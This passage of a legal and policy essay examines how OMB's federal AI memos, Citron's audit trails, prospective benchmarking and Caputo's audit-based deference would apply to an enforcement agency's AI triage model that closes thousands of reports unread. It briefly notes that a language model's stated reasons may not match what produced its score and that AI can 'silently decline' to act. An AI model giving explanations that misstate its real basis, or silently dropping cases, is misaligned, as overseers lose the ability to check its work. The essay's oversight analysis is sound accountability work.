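*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is binding on federal agencies and imposes its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. Where appropriate, they must also offer people affected by its decisions human review and a chance to appeal.

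The rules exempt an agency's assessment of an AI system that is the target of enforcement but, according to a footnote, still cover AI that the agency uses to carry out enforcement. They would therefore apply to a scanner that read a developer's transcripts for an enforcement agency.

It is less clear whether such a scanner is high-impact. It qualifies only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something important, such as civil rights, health or critical infrastructure. Having a human approve the decision doesn't in itself exempt a system, but OMB notes that AI can be one step in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

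The agency can plausibly say that its officials' judgment is the basis for what it does with the 2,000 reports that staff read, but the score is the only basis for leaving the other 8,000 unread. If closing a report unread counts as a decision with a significant effect on health and safety, the model is high-impact because of those 8,000 reports. OMB's general description of AI risks supports this reading, since it includes cases in which an AI system "silently declines to take an action", but that phrase is not part of the definition of high-impact AI.

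OMB also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including law enforcement's risk assessments of individuals, the detection of fraud against government services, and the enforcement of sanctions and export controls. The list doesn't include choosing which companies to inspect or which complaints to read. The presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, and an official can document why a particular use doesn't qualify.

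Agencies seem to read the definition narrowly. OMB's list includes screening people before federal employment, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants is unlikely to be high-impact. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory in which agencies classed 445 of 3,611 AI uses, about 12%, as high-impact. The health department's share was below 1%.

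If the triage model were classed as high-impact, a named person would have to sign an acceptance of its risks, including the risk of missing a case like the pharmacist's. Agencies can avoid some of the requirements for high-impact systems, since small, short pilots are exempt and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Agencies now have to disclose those waivers publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

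A later OMB memo on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to include neutrality terms in contracts for these models and to give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. This reporting works better for biased summaries than for biased scores, because staff who never open the low-scored reports have little chance to notice that the model scored some of them unfairly.

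OMB can press an agency to follow these rules, but the patient can't, because the main memo states that it creates no rights for the public.

### Proposals for making agencies answer

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), law professor Danielle Citron responded to computer systems that were wrongly cutting off people's public benefits. Citron proposed that such systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the people affected could get proper notice. Hearing officers would have to explain how much they had relied on the computer, and agencies would train them to resist automation bias.

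An audit trail would help with the pharmacist's report. It would preserve the score, the model version and the cut-off for an investigator to examine after the patient's injury. But the rest of Citron's scheme applies to people who are about to lose something, such as a benefit, and are entitled to a hearing. Neither the pharmacist nor the patient was in that position when the model closed the report. A trail is also less informative when a language model produces the score, because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced it. Citron was writing about systems that applied coded rules, which a log can list.

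In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose "prospective benchmarking", in which agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the machine. Agencies, courts and the public could then compare the two sets of results and correct the machine's errors. The equivalent for triage is the random sample that the IRS already uses to check its scores.

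If staff read 400 of the 8,000 low-scored reports, chosen at random, the pharmacist's report would have a 5% chance of being among them. Benchmarking would therefore probably not have saved this patient, though it could show that the model was missing many serious reports.

At ten minutes per report, the sample would take only about 67 hours a year. Following up the reports would take longer, because staff often can't tell from a few paragraphs whether a complaint is true. The harder problem is getting an agency to do it, because a bad result would embarrass the agency and at present no court is likely to order the exercise.

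To solve this, Caputo proposes that agencies document each important AI system in a "Model and System Dossier" covering its purpose, data, tests, monitoring and changes, and have auditors verify their work. In return, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit." Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed. Judges wouldn't have to evaluate the model themselves, and one audit could cover thousands of decisions.

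The dossier would apply to systems that agencies rely on to make regulations or decide individual cases. Caputo contrasts a system that recommends denying disability benefits, which needs extensive documentation, with one that "sorts incoming mail", which doesn't. The agency in the example could describe its triage model as a mail sorter. This distinction seems wrong, because a model that decides which letters nobody opens can do as much harm as one that recommends denials. Caputo also asks whether people review every output, only flagged cases or none, which suggests a better test.

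If Caputo's scheme covered triage, it would also require notice when a new version of a model substantially changed the results. This would catch a change of supplier that altered which reports staff read. But the scheme rewards an audit with judicial deference, which helps an agency only if a court might otherwise rule against it. *Heckler* already protects most decisions not to act, so an agency would have little reason to do the audit.

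The audit could also mislead if auditors tested the model only on reports that staff had already investigated. They would not know how many serious cases were among the other reports, a problem called selective labels, and might certify a model that missed most serious cases. Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots and would add outside auditors, including CAISI. CAISI uses scanners itself, so someone else would have to audit its scanners.

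Congress could get around *Heckler* by making benchmarking a legal duty. A statute could require an agency to read a stated number of randomly chosen low-scored reports each year and publish what it finds. A court would then have a clear standard to apply, as it did for union elections. The pharmacist might still be unable to sue, since nobody is entitled to have their report included in a random sample. A duty to read every report from hospital staff would give the pharmacist a stronger claim, but the agency would need enough people to read them.
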